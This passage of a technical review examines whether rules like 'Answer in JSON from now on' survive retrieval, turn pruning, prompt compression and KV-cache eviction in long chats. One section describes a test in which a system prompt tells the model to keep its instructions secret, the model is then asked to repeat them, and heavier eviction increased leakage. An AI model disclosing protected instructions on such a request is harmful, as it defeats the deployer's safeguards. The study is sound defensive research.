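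Pan and colleagues' results make the low scores look even stranger. In their tests on the same benchmark, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 50 out of 100 with no history and about 63 with each of two summary methods. The model and rating instructions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a summary should not usually make a model perform far worse than it would with no history. The low scores seem more likely to come from a problem in the implementation, such as a poor summary prompt or an input that confused Mistral-7B, than from a weakness of all summaries. The same may be true of LLMLingua-2, which Hong and colleagues ran with its default settings.

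### The 2026 revision

In October 2026, the group published a revision, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, which shortens the system's name to REA. In the original paper, they called the fall to 1.95 "definitive counter-evidence" against relying on semantic memory alone. In the revision, they concluded more narrowly that removing the instructional memory sharply reduces compliance "in this setting".

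The revision also tests two more models. The complete system raised SmolLM2-1.7B's overall quality score across all of MT-Eval from 5.75 to 6.24, and Vicuna-7B's from 6.25 to 6.93. The revision doesn't repeat the tests that removed components with either model, so the evidence that retrieval drops the rules still comes from Mistral-7B alone. There seems to be no independent replication.

The two versions also describe different set-ups. The original describes training on 10,000 conversations and an upper threshold of 0.8, while the revision gives 40,000 conversations and 0.7. The average time per reply on Long-MT-Bench+ is 29 seconds in the original and 9 seconds in the revision. Yet the four compliance scores and all the main quality scores are the same to two decimal places. Training on four times as much data would normally change at least some of them, so the scores probably come from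 a single set of runs, and it is unclear which description matches those runs.

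## What do larger benchmarks of long conversations show about retrieval and instructions?

The compliance test in the Rhea study used 28 short conversations and one small model. Three larger benchmarks use longer conversations and more models to compare retrieval with the full history. In all three, a good reply depends on something the user said much earlier.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a set of 100 machine-written conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens each. PrefEval, from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model's answers fit the user's likes and dislikes. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name, in which the user mentions a goal, value or circumstance that should affect a much later answer.

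| Benchmark | What the user says early on | What the user asks much later |
|---|---|---|
| BEAM | "Always provide detailed financial breakdowns when I ask about budgeting decisions" | How to allocate funds for the next quarter |
| PrefEval | "I dislike eating seafood due to an allergy" | Which Japanese dishes to try on a visit |
| LoCoMo-Plus | That an important exam is coming up and distractions are unwelcome | Whether to start watching a popular new TV series |

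None of the three benchmarks contains a rule like "Answer in JSON from now on", which applies to every reply regardless of subject. BEAM comes closest because some of its instructions concern the form of the reply, but each applies to only one subject. The preferences in PrefEval and the goals in LoCoMo-Plus limit what the assistant should recommend. In the LoCoMo-Plus example, the user doesn't tell the assistant to do anything.

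These benchmarks therefore provide only indirect evidence about the JSON rule. They are still useful because they differ in how closely a turn resembles the later question and in how many other turns also resemble that question. These two factors determine whether similarity ranking keeps the turn.

### When little else in the conversation is on the subject

PrefEval contains 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday subjects, such as restaurants, pets and fitness. Zhao and colleagues designed each question so that an ordinary answer would probably conflict with the preference. For instance, a user who dislikes jazz might ask what to do in New Orleans, where many attractions involve jazz. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats between people and language models.

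This arrangement suits similarity retrieval. The remark about seafood and the question about Japanese dishes are both about food, and few of the inserted exchanges are, so a search for the five exchanges most similar to the question has a good chance of including the remark.

The researchers compared several ways of presenting the conversation. In one, the model received the full history and the question. In another, it also received a sentence reminding it to consider the user's stated preferences, without restating them. In a third, an embedding model selected the five exchanges most similar to the question for the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice version of the task, at the longest input for which each model has a score. Only one of the four options fits the preference, so random guessing would score about 25%.

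| Model | Input length (tokens) | Full history | Full history with reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,000 | 42 | 59 | 80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,000 | 48 | 76 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 23,000 | 47 | 56 | 75 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 23,000 | 50 | 67 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 103,000 | 43 | 68 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 103,000 | 49 | 74 | 78 |

Retrieval did best for all six models when they chose from a list. When they wrote their own recommendations, it did best for most of them, but the reminder worked about as well or better for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 8x7B.

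Mistral 7B is also Rhea's base model. Retrieval raised the model's score from 47 to 75 percent in PrefEval but sharply reduced compliance with format rules in the Rhea study. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect if similarity search finds instructions that share the question's subject and misses those that don't.

The reminder results show that the full-history scores are a weak standard to beat. At 103,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet's own recommendations respected the preference 8 percent of the time without the reminder and 55 percent of the time with it. The preference was already in the model's input, and the reminder only told the model to consider preferences, so it improved compliance rather than retention.

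Zhao and colleagues also tested newer models on restaurant recommendations for travellers. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, the reminder raised GPT-4o's rate of following the preference from 7 to 98 percent. After 300 turns, it raised GPT-4o's rate only from 5 to 23 percent, but that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, from 14 to 98 percent. These models could clearly follow the preference, but usually didn't without the reminder.

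Retrieval may also have worked partly as a reminder, because it moves the preference out of a long history and places it among a few exchanges that the model can treat as relevant. PrefEval is good evidence that similarity search can find a preference on the same subject as the question, but the size of the improvement also depends on how badly these models used the full history.

### When the whole conversation is on the subject

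BEAM's conversations follow one person through a long project, such as investing in rental property or building a program that posts to social media. Language models wrote each conversation from a plan with several stages. GPT-4.1 added one user instruction to each stage, each in the form "Always [action] when I ask about [condition]". The researchers required the words "when I ask about" so they could test the instruction later. In the social media project, for example, the user tells the assistant to give exact version numbers whenever they ask about integration details.

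Such an instruction names the subject it applies to, so it has some similarity to the questions it governs. But like the rule about version numbers in the worked example, it can rank below ordinary turns on the same subject. BEAM's conversations contain many such turns. The property investor discusses budgets, mortgages and repair costs throughout, so a question about next quarter's funds closely matches many turns besides the instruction about financial breakdowns.

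Tavakoli and colleagues tested a simple retrieval method. They treated each user message and its reply as one unit, embedded the units with a small model from the BGE family, and passed the five most similar units to the language model. A conversation of a million tokens contains 1,067 user messages on average, so the model received less than half a percent of the exchanges.

They compared this with the full history and with their own system, LIGHT, which combines retrieval with the latest exchanges and running notes. A language model scored each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several criteria, such as whether the answer about next quarter's funds contained an itemised list of costs. The table shows the average scores on the instruction questions, in the order full history / retrieval / LIGHT.

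| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.400 / 0.375 / 0.362 | 0.304 / 0.350 / 0.295 | 0.383 / 0.300 / 0.419 | 0.175 / 0.200 / 0.350 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.412 / 0.375 / 0.412 | 0.403 / 0.447 / 0.390 | 0.440 / 0.338 / 0.433 | 0.250 / 0.350 / 0.500 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.275 / 0.287 / 0.362 | 0.133 / 0.334 / 0.280 | 0.120 / 0.290 / 0.380 | 0.025 / 0.125 / 0.250 |
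| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.425 / 0.350 / 0.400 | 0.244 / 0.286 / 0.342 | 0.226 / 0.271 / 0.394 | 0.075 / 0.175 / 0.250 |

Models given the "full history" sometimes received only part of it. Qwen2.5-32B received at most 128,000 tokens, so it missed most of any conversation of 500,000 tokens or more. At 10 million tokens, each of the four models received only the most recent part that fit in its context window. In the remaining ten comparisons, where the model had all or nearly all of the conversation, retrieval scored higher in six and lower in four.

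Llama-4-Maverick's results are mixed on whether retrieval loses instructions. Retrieval lowered its score from 0.440 to 0.338 at a million tokens, which would be consistent with lost instructions, but raised it from 0.403 to 0.447 at 500,000 tokens.

The samples are too small to support strong conclusions about either difference. BEAM has two instruction questions per conversation, and the steps between the scores imply about 70 such questions at each of these two lengths. With that many questions, the loss at a million tokens is equivalent to seven questions dropping from full marks to zero, and the gain at 500,000 tokens is equivalent to three rising from zero to full marks.

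With the full history, Gemini-2.0-flash's score fell from 0.275 at 100,000 tokens to 0.120 at a million, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 0.425 to 0.226, while Llama-4-Maverick's held steady. At a million tokens, retrieval did better than the full history for the two models whose scores had fallen, and worse for Llama-4-Maverick. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Current models read long inputs much better, so they would probably resemble Llama-4-Maverick, and retrieval would help them less.

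### What the BEAM instruction scores measure

Qwen2.5-32B's score of 0.383 at a million tokens is suspiciously high, because the model could process only about an eighth of the conversation. Tavakoli and colleagues found that, at this length, only about 9 percent of the evidence for their questions is in the last tenth of the conversation and less than 1 percent is in the first tenth. Those figures cover all kinds of questions, but if the instructions are spread at all similarly, most of the tested instructions were outside the part the model processed. It still scored almost as well as it did on the short conversations, and better than it did with retrieval.

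Some replies probably met the criteria without the instruction. Many assistants would answer a question about allocating funds with a breakdown by category even if the user had never asked for one. The model may also have copied the requested style from earlier replies in the part of the conversation it could read. Tavakoli and colleagues didn't ask the same questions after a conversation without the instruction, so the number of points a model would get without it is unknown. If that number is large, real differences in retention would produce only small differences in score.

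The scores also depend on whether the model answers at all, because the judge gives zero to any reply that doesn't address the question. BEAM also has "abstention" questions, which ask for information that isn't in the conversation, and the model earns credit for saying so. At a million tokens with the full history, Gemini-2.0-flash scored 0.642 on these and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.221. A model that readily says it has no information does well on abstention questions but scores zero on any instruction question it declines to answer. This may partly explain Gemini's score of 0.120 on instruction questions.

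One of the paper's examples has the same problem. The user asks the assistant to give the number of team members whenever a question concerns mentoring, and later asks about recent mentoring activities. The full version of LIGHT answers that the user is mentoring three junior editors. Without its notes, LIGHT replies that the context mentions no recent mentoring. The second reply fails the test because a fact is missing, so we can't tell from it whether the instruction was in the context.

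Abstention also distorts the overall average, the figure a developer is most likely to look at. For Llama-4-Maverick at a million tokens, retrieval raised the average over all ten categories by almost a fifth, from 0.259 to 0.307, even though the score on instructions dropped by almost a quarter. The whole rise came from the abstention questions, where the score went from 0.221 to 0.742, since a model that sees only five exchanges has less material for inventing an answer. Without that category, the average is 0.263 for the full history and 0.259 for retrieval.

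### Running notes alongside retrieval

LIGHT gives the model material from three sources:

- **Retrieved exchanges.** After each exchange, a language model extracts the people, things and details mentioned and writes a short summary. LIGHT embeds these, compares them with the later question, and returns the original exchanges behind the best matches.
- **The latest exchanges,** word for word.
- **A scratchpad.** After each exchange, a language model also writes notes on whatever seems important, and LIGHT merges them with the earlier notes. When the notes exceed 30,000 tokens, another model compresses them to 15,000.

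The scratchpad can preserve an instruction even when the question doesn't resemble it. In the mentoring example, the notes record that the user "requested to always include the number of team members" when discussing mentoring.

LIGHT beat plain retrieval on instructions for all four models at both 1 million and 10 million tokens, with a margin of 0.09 to 0.12 at 1 million. At 500,000 tokens, it did worse than plain retrieval for three of the four. Compared with using the full history at 1 million tokens, LIGHT made no real difference for Llama-4-Maverick but helped Gemini-2.0-flash and GPT-4.1-nano a lot.

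The more informative test, run with Qwen2.5-32B, removed LIGHT's components one at a time. The table compares the instruction questions with BEAM's "information extraction" questions, which ask for a fact from the conversation.

| Version of LIGHT | Instructions (100K / 500K / 1M tokens) | Facts (100K / 500K / 1M tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.362 / 0.295 / 0.419 | 0.479 / 0.506 / 0.366 |
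| Without retrieval | 0.375 / 0.307 / 0.427 | 0.329 / 0.254 / 0.246 |
| Without scratchpad | 0.287 / 0.316 / 0.335 | 0.510 / 0.466 / 0.391 |

Removing retrieval lowered fact scores a lot at every length, but it did not lower instruction scores below 10 million tokens. Removing the scratchpad made little difference to fact scores but lowered the instruction score at 100,000 and 1 million tokens, though not at 500,000. At 10 million tokens, removing either component halved the instruction score from 0.350 to 0.175, but the benchmark has only about 20 instruction questions at that length.

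This is the best support in BEAM for the view that similarity search suits facts and that instructions need something else. The differences for instructions are again small, about six questions for the scratchpad at a million tokens. The retrieval result is more convincing because it repeats at three conversation lengths and because the same change lowered the factual scores so much.

An instruction saved in the scratchpad may still not reach the input. When a question arrives, LIGHT splits the notes into passages, a language model judges whether each one is relevant to the question, and only the relevant ones are included. Removing this filter lowered the BEAM instruction score at a million tokens from 0.419 to 0.351. But every BEAM instruction names its subject, so the filter can match a note about mentoring with a question about mentoring. A note that the user wants JSON has no such link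 to a question about football. The filtering model might keep the note because it applies to every reply, or discard it as unrelated to the question, as a similarity search would. BEAM doesn't test which would happen, because it has no instructions of this kind.

### Retrieving more exchanges

Tavakoli and colleagues also varied the number of exchanges that LIGHT retrieves, again using Qwen2.5-32B. The scores below are for the instruction questions.

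| Tokens in conversation | 5 exchanges | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.475 | 0.462 |
| 500,000 | 0.295 | 0.341 | 0.390 | 0.373 |
| 1 million | 0.419 | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.446 |
| 10 million | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.450 | 0.400 |

Going from 5 exchanges to 15 raised the score at every length, by about 0.1 at three of them. The drop to 0.150 at 10 million tokens is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample. The score on factual questions, by contrast, fell from 0.479 to 0.412 at 100,000 tokens and hardly changed at 500,000 or a million.

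A likely explanation is that the exchange containing a fact usually ranks in the top five, while the one containing an instruction often ranks a little lower, behind other exchanges on the same subject. Retrieving ten more exchanges then includes many of the instructions, but it would probably still miss a JSON rule, which could rank in the hundreds in a conversation of a thousand exchanges.

Replacing the small BGE embedding model with a larger one barely changed the instruction scores for plain retrieval. GPT-4.1-nano's score went from 0.350 to 0.337 at 100,000 tokens, from 0.286 to 0.303 at 500,000 and from 0.271 to 0.269 at a million. LIGHT's scores rose by 0.02 to 0.06 with the larger model.

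### When the question doesn't resemble the needed turn

LoCoMo-Plus is the only one of the three benchmarks whose makers deliberately removed the similarity. It extends LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations whose questions mostly ask for facts. Li and colleagues call the early remark a "cue" and the later question a "trigger", and they produced the pairs in five steps:

1. A language model wrote short dialogues in which a speaker reveals a circumstance, a goal, a value or the cause of something.
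2. People kept only the dialogues worth remembering, meaning those that would still affect what a good assistant should say much later.
3. A language model wrote a question for each one. The question had to depend on the cue without resembling it, and to seem open to several reasonable answers for anyone who had forgotten the cue.
4. The researchers scored each pair with BM25 and with an embedding model called MPNet, and threw out the pairs that were too similar.
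5. People checked that a helpful answer to each remaining question really required the cue.

The researchers then inserted the pairs into LoCoMo's existing conversations, with a gap between cue and question. They used a language model to judge whether each reply took the cue into account. Its judgments agreed with those of two human judges at rates of 0.80 and 0.82, while the humans agreed with each other at a rate of 0.90.

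The relation between the items in these pairs is closer to that between a format rule and a question about sport than it is in BEAM or PrefEval. If retrieval fails because of dissimilarity, it should perform much worse relative to the full history here than it does on ordinary factual questions. Li and colleagues tested retrieval and the full history with GPT-4o. Their retrieval methods used three OpenAI embedding models and gave GPT-4o the five most similar segments of the conversation. They also tested three complete memory systems: Mem0, A-Mem, and SeCom, which Pan and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Long-MT-Bench+.

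| What GPT-4o received | Factual questions (LoCoMo) | LoCoMo-Plus | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.99 | 21.05 | 33% |
| Retrieval, text-embedding-small | 37.23 | 12.29 | 33% |
| Retrieval, text-embedding-ada-002 | 37.38 | 13.91 | 37% |
| Retrieval, text-embedding-large | 45.32 | 15.55 | 34% |
| SeCom | 57.53 | 14.90 | 26% |
| Mem0 | 57.24 | 15.80 | 28% |
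| A-Mem | 59.64 | 17.20 | 29% |

All three retrieval methods score well below the full history on both LoCoMo-Plus and factual questions, so their low LoCoMo-Plus scores alone don't show that retrieval loses the cues. Plain retrieval and the full history both score about a third as high on LoCoMo-Plus as on factual questions. On these figures, dissimilarity between cue and question hurts retrieval no more than it hurts a model given the full history.

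Scores are very low even with the full history. GPT-4o had the cue in its input every time but took account of it in only about one case in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 26 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in connecting the cue with the question. An assistant that simply recommends a TV series to a user who mentioned an exam earlier hasn't disobeyed an instruction. "Answer in JSON from now on" requires no such inference, so these low scores are weak evidence of how well the same models would follow a format rule.

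The memory systems do fit the prediction. They reach 91 to 95 percent of the full-history score on factual questions, but only 71 to 82 percent on LoCoMo-Plus, where the cue and the question are dissimilar. However, these systems also select what to store and in what form, so they may have lost some of the cues before any similarity search took place. For example, they could easily have left out a remark about wanting fewer distractions as too minor to record.

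The result for plain retrieval is less reassuring than it looks, partly because retrieval did surprisingly badly on the factual questions. On those that depend on a single fact, which should be the easiest for a similarity search, it scored between 39 and 50, while the full history scored 78 and Mem0 scored 80. Something other than dissimilarity was already lowering its scores, perhaps the way the researchers divided the conversations. A retrieval method that worked well on facts could therefore show a larger drop from facts to instructions.

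Some replies may also satisfy the judge by luck. A cautious assistant might advise anyone to watch a new series in moderation, which suits a student with an exam even if the assistant has forgotten the exam. Li and colleagues report no scores for GPT-4o without the cue. The lowest score for any model with the full history is 9.57, from the small Qwen2.5-7B, so luck probably adds no more than about 10 points.

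Subtracting even 10 points would leave 11 for the full history and between 2 and 6 for retrieval, so retrieval would keep between a fifth and a half of the benefit of having the cue. On factual questions, without any such correction, it keeps between 59 and 72 percent of the full-history score. It would then be wrong to conclude that dissimilarity does retrieval no extra harm.

Li and colleagues report only the final scores, so their results don't show how often the five retrieved segments included the cue. The InMind tests did measure this, and simple retrieval supplied the needed fact at most 6.4 percent of the time. If the rate was similar in LoCoMo-Plus, most of the 12 to 16 points for retrieval came from replies that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the cue.

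## What happens when turns or tokens are pruned without a question to compare them with?

Pruning usually happens before the user asks the next question. In principle this suits a rule like "Answer in JSON from now on", which applies whatever the question is, but whether the rule survives depends on what the pruning method scores.

Pruning methods commonly score text in one of three ways. Embedding selection favours turns that are typical of the conversation but don't repeat each other. LLMLingua-2 uses a trained classifier to label words as worth keeping or not. Cache eviction deletes parts of the language model's stored record of the text, usually according to position or attention. Only embedding selection measures semantic similarity, but the other two can also lose a rule for other reasons.

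### Comparing each turn with the average of the conversation

The usual form of embedding selection is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, designed to reduce repetition in search results and summaries. It normally compares each text with a question. If there is no question, the average of the whole document can take its place, as Goldstein and Carbonell explain in *Summarization*. For a conversation, the score of a turn t is

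MMR(t) = λ × cos(t, m) − (1 − λ) × max cos(t, s)

Here m is the average of all the turns' embeddings, and s is any turn the system has already selected. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between favoring typical turns and favoring turns that differ from those already selected. The system picks the turn with the highest score, recalculates the scores of the others and repeats until it has enough turns.

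An unusual turn scores lower for being far from the average, but it also loses less for resembling turns already picked. Take nine copies of the invented football turn (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and one JSON rule (0.1, 0.1, 1). Their average is (0.82, 0.1, 0.19), which has a cosine of 0.99 with a football turn and 0.33 with the rule. With λ at 0.5, the system picks a football turn first. A second football turn would then score 0.5 × 0.99 − 0.5 × 1, or about zero, while the rule scores 0.5 × 0.33 − 0.5 × 0.22, or about 0.06, so the system picks the rule second.

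That result depends on λ and on how similar the turns are. With λ at 0.7, the football turn scores 0.40 and the rule 0.17, so the rule comes last. Real turns about football also differ from each other. If another football turn had a cosine of 0.8 with the average and 0.6 with the turn already selected, it would score 0.10 at a λ of 0.5 and rank above the rule. Any other odd turn, such as a "thanks" or a remark about the weather, also gets the bonus for novelty.

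### Labelling each word "keep" or "drop"

In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat pruning as a labelling task. They gave GPT-4 meeting transcripts in pieces of up to 512 tokens and told it to delete unimportant words without changing, reordering or adding any. A program then labelled each original word "preserve" or "discard", depending on whether GPT-4 had kept it. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict these labels from the text on both sides of each word.

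To cut a text to 30 percent of its length, the software ranks all its words by their probability of being labeled "preserve", keeps the top 30 percent and leaves them in their original order. The ranking doesn't use a question or a similarity score.

This method can delete part of a rule. "Answer in JSON from now on" might become "Answer JSON", which could be read as a request about a single reply. Dropping "not" from "do not delete any emails until I confirm" would be worse. Those two cases are invented, but the paper shows a comparable loss. In its example, the original text describes three recommended resolutions, while the compressed text still mentions three but describes only two.

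LLMLingua-2 does well on text with a lot of redundancy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 86.9 percent of questions correctly with about a third of the tokens from a meeting transcript, compared with 87.8 percent with the full transcript. On school maths problems, cutting the prompt's worked examples to a fifth of their length made no real difference to accuracy, which was 79.1 percent with the shortened examples and 78.9 percent with the full ones.

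A standing instruction is short and most of its words matter, so it is more like the maths problem itself than the worked examples. In tests for *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), three models solved only 20 to 35 percent of the same kind of maths problems after LLMLingua-2 compressed the questions at its default rate. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) warns that results from meetings, long documents and maths may not carry over to the instructions in working systems. LLMLingua-2 may have scored low in the Rhea study because of a faulty set-up, but it also retained almost no instructions in the ConPact benchmark.

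### A test with goals and revised details

Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *TPBench*, compared seven ways of choosing which turns to keep. They used two collections of conversations, SGD and MultiWOZ, in which users look for hotels, trains and other services. People had annotated these conversations with the user's current choices, such as a price or a departure time, so the researchers could find the turn where a choice changed. The benchmark asks three kinds of question, which the researchers call probes:

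- What was the user's initial goal?
- What is the current value of a detail that the user revised?
- What are the user's task and the current value of a detail that changed in the second half of the conversation?

These probes test goals and booking details rather than format rules, but they are relevant because a user can also state a rule in the first turn or change it later.

Each method kept 30 percent of the turns, and Llama 3.1 8B answered using only those turns. The table shows the share of correct answers on SGD.

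| Turns the model received | Initial goal | Revised detail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.487 | 0.691 | 0.652 |
| Embedding selection (MMR) | 0.178 | 0.309 | 0.128 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.060 |
| Most attention received | 0.493 | 0.114 | 0.168 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.493 | 0.283 | 0.288 |
| Earliest | 0.480 | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| Latest | 0.010 | 0.254 | 0.065 |
| Random | 0.145 | 0.278 | 0.162 |

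The scores for the initial goal are low even with the full history because an answer must share at least two content words with the user's first sentence. Scores in the "both" column can be higher because they require only one shared content word.

Methods that reliably keep the first turn do about as well on the initial goal as the full history. Embedding selection scores 0.178, not much better than random selection. Park and colleagues suggest that a rule against repetition can give an opening request less weight once later turns return to the same topic. Goldstein and Carbonell had made an exception for openings in their 1998 summariser, which automatically included a document's first sentence if it was long enough, because an opening tends to set the context.

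Embedding selection scored highest of the seven methods on revised details, but it beat random selection by only 0.03, and each method's score varied by about that much between samples. On MultiWOZ, random selection scored highest at 0.314, while embedding selection scored 0.292. These results provide little evidence that closeness to the average, even with a bonus for novelty, identifies the turns that matter.

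Most of the errors came from losing the revised value during pruning. Embedding selection kept that value in 35 percent of the SGD conversations, and the model answered correctly in 81 percent of the conversations where it did.

The comparison has some flaws. For embedding selection, LLMLingua-2 and the attention method, the model received text without speaker labels, and rounding sometimes left these methods with one turn fewer than the others. The researchers have no record of which model produced the embeddings for the main test. LLMLingua-2 normally deletes words, but here the researchers averaged its labels over each turn and kept or dropped whole turns, so the result doesn't show how it changes a rule's wording.

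### What the model does when an update is missing

A shortened conversation might produce worse answers because it is shorter. To rule this out, Park and colleagues took full conversations and deleted only the turn in which the user changed a detail. For comparison, they instead deleted an irrelevant turn by the same speaker, matched as closely as possible for length and position.

| Deleted from the full history | SGD | MultiWOZ |
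|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| The turn with the update | 0.508 | 0.391 |
| One matched irrelevant turn | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| The update and every turn that states the new value | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| The same number of matched irrelevant turns | 0.648 | 0.811 |

Accuracy fell only when the deleted turns contained the needed information. Many answers stayed correct without the update turn because another turn, often the assistant's confirmation, repeated the new value. A format rule may be less protected, since an assistant that replies "ok" doesn't repeat the rule.

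The model almost never reported missing information. When the update and its repetitions were deleted, it declined to answer in about 1 percent of cases and gave the old value in 48 percent of the MultiWOZ cases, up from 6 percent with the full history. If the same happens with standing instructions, a user who switched from JSON to plain text could start getting JSON again, with no warning that the system had dropped the change.

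Pruning can also separate two pieces of text that make sense only together. *Relevant but Incomplete* uses the term "referential dangling" for cases where the shortened text contains the answer but not the passage that explains whom or what it refers to. It reports this for all six compressors tested, in up to 60 percent of examples on one set of questions. Restoring the missing paragraph and removing others to keep the length the same raised a small model's accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. A stronger model didn't solve the problem, as GPT-5.5 was 8.8 points less accurate on another set of questions with compressed text than with both needed paragraphs. The tests concerned facts, but an instruction such as "do the same for the other reports" has the same weakness, because it is useless without the turn that explains what "the same" means.

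### Deleting entries from the model's cache

As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. To generate the next token, the layer computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with the stored keys:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns the results of comparing queries with keys into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Attention to a token is the weight on its value.

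The cache grows with every token, so eviction deletes some keys and values to save memory. The written conversation stays the same, but the model can no longer attend to the deleted entries. Eviction requires access to the model's internals, so someone who only sends text to a commercial model can't use it.

The entries of QKᵀ are dot products, which cosine similarity also uses. But the model learns its queries and keys in order to predict text, so a high entry doesn't mean that two texts share a subject. Some eviction methods don't use attention at all.

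| Method | Entries it keeps | Which of two instructions it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first four and the most recent | The later one |
| H2O | Those that later tokens attend to most, on average | The later one |
| SnapKV | The last few, and those they attend to most | The later one |
| TOVA | Those that the last token attends to most | The more forceful one |
| K-Norm | Those with the shortest key vectors | The earlier one |

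The last column comes from *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025), which examined how much of each instruction survived. The paper's explanations for the pattern are tentative, but three of the five methods disadvantage a rule from the start of a conversation.

A token that matters a great deal for a later reply may also receive little attention before that reply begins. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, therefore let the model draft the first two tokens of its answer with the full cache before they evict anything. That helps with the current answer, but if the system keeps using the shortened cache, it has to answer later questions from what is left. *IntentKV* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods designed for single prompts, because the user's aims change from turn to turn.

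*KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes H2O as unsuitable for conversations because it deletes cache entries permanently. It recommends alternatives such as RocketKV-MT, which keeps every entry and limits only which ones the model uses in the current turn. The model can then use a skipped rule again in a later turn, but keeping every entry saves no memory.

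Park and colleagues also tested cache eviction, and some methods did much better than turn selection. On revised details in MultiWOZ, SnapKV scored 0.689 and StreamingLLM 0.584 with 30 percent of the cache, while the best turn selector scored 0.329 on the same sample. This may be partly because the model processes the whole conversation before eviction, so the entries for later tokens can carry information from earlier ones. But ChunkKV, which deletes entries in blocks, scored only 0.093, and about a fifth of its replies were malformed.

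### When a prompt contains several instructions

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing format rules. They used 541 prompts from a modified version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as to answer in a certain language. They applied the five eviction methods in the table to two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and compressed only the instructions.

The models lost some kinds of instruction much faster than others. When the prompt contained several instructions and StreamingLLM evicted few entries, Llama almost always used the required language, but its compliance fell quickly as StreamingLLM evicted more. Some of this unevenness also occurred with a single instruction, so certain instructions must be harder to preserve, but it began at lighter compression when the prompt contained several. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to "eviction bias",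 in which a method deletes a larger share of one instruction than of another.

They examined this bias with two-part system prompts. The "defense" told the model not to disclose its instructions and to refuse if asked about them. The "directive" was an instruction from IFEval. They first gave the model an ordinary request to see if it followed the directive, then separately asked it to repeat all its instructions. They scored leakage by how much of the directive's wording appeared in the reply in the original order.

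When the defense came first, the models generally kept following the directive even when eviction removed most of the cache, but they became much more likely to reveal it. Leakage fell again at the highest levels of eviction because too little of the directive remained for the models to repeat. When the directive came first, compliance with it fell quickly instead. In most cases, the methods kept more of whichever instruction came last. Swapping the order did not fully reverse the results, though, and the extent of the reversal varied with the method and model.

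A developer who tested only the directive in the original order would have concluded that compression was harmless.

### Protecting instructions from eviction

Chen and colleagues tested two changes that leave the total number of entries the same. Whitelisting marks certain tokens that the system must never evict, in this case the core wording of the defense. Fair eviction keeps the same proportion of each instruction:

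b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in instruction X or Y, and b is the number the system keeps. If the instructions have 80 and 40 tokens and there is room for 60, the system keeps 40 and 20. It then uses the original eviction method to choose which tokens to keep within each instruction.

The researchers measured the benefit by averaging the gain in compliance with the directive and the reduction in its leakage. The table shows the results when eviction removed 40 to 70 percent of the cache.

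| Method | Whitelisting, Llama / Qwen | Fair eviction, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 / 0.169 | 0.220 / 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 / 0.124 | 0.047 / 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 / 0.070 | 0.025 / 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 / 0.114 | 0.006 / 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 / 0.082 | 0.024 / 0.014 |

A score of 0.220 could mean that leakage fell by 0.44 while compliance stayed the same. The gains are large for StreamingLLM, which had a strong bias towards the later instruction. Several of the other gains are smaller than their variation across eviction levels, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

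Fair eviction, which removes an equal share of each part of the conversation, would probably do little for a short rule in a long chat. If the system removes 70 percent of a 10,000-token conversation, a ten-token rule keeps three tokens. Even if those are well chosen, they may not preserve an instruction like "Answer in JSON". Whitelisting the whole rule would use only ten of the 3,000 remaining tokens.

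Either method requires identifying which tokens belong to an instruction. That is easy for a system prompt, which the developer writes in advance and can mark up by hand. Chen and colleagues suggest that a language model could find the instructions automatically, but they tested only fixed prompts, not conversations in which a user adds a rule partway through.

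## Do summaries written by a language model keep the instructions?

In published tests, summaries written by a language model often lose standing instructions. The share lost ranges from 2 percent to all of them, depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of history. Similarity search is therefore not the whole problem, because compaction loses instructions without using a similarity score, even though the model that writes the summary can understand that a rule such as "Answer in JSON from now on" still applies.

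### What the summary is for

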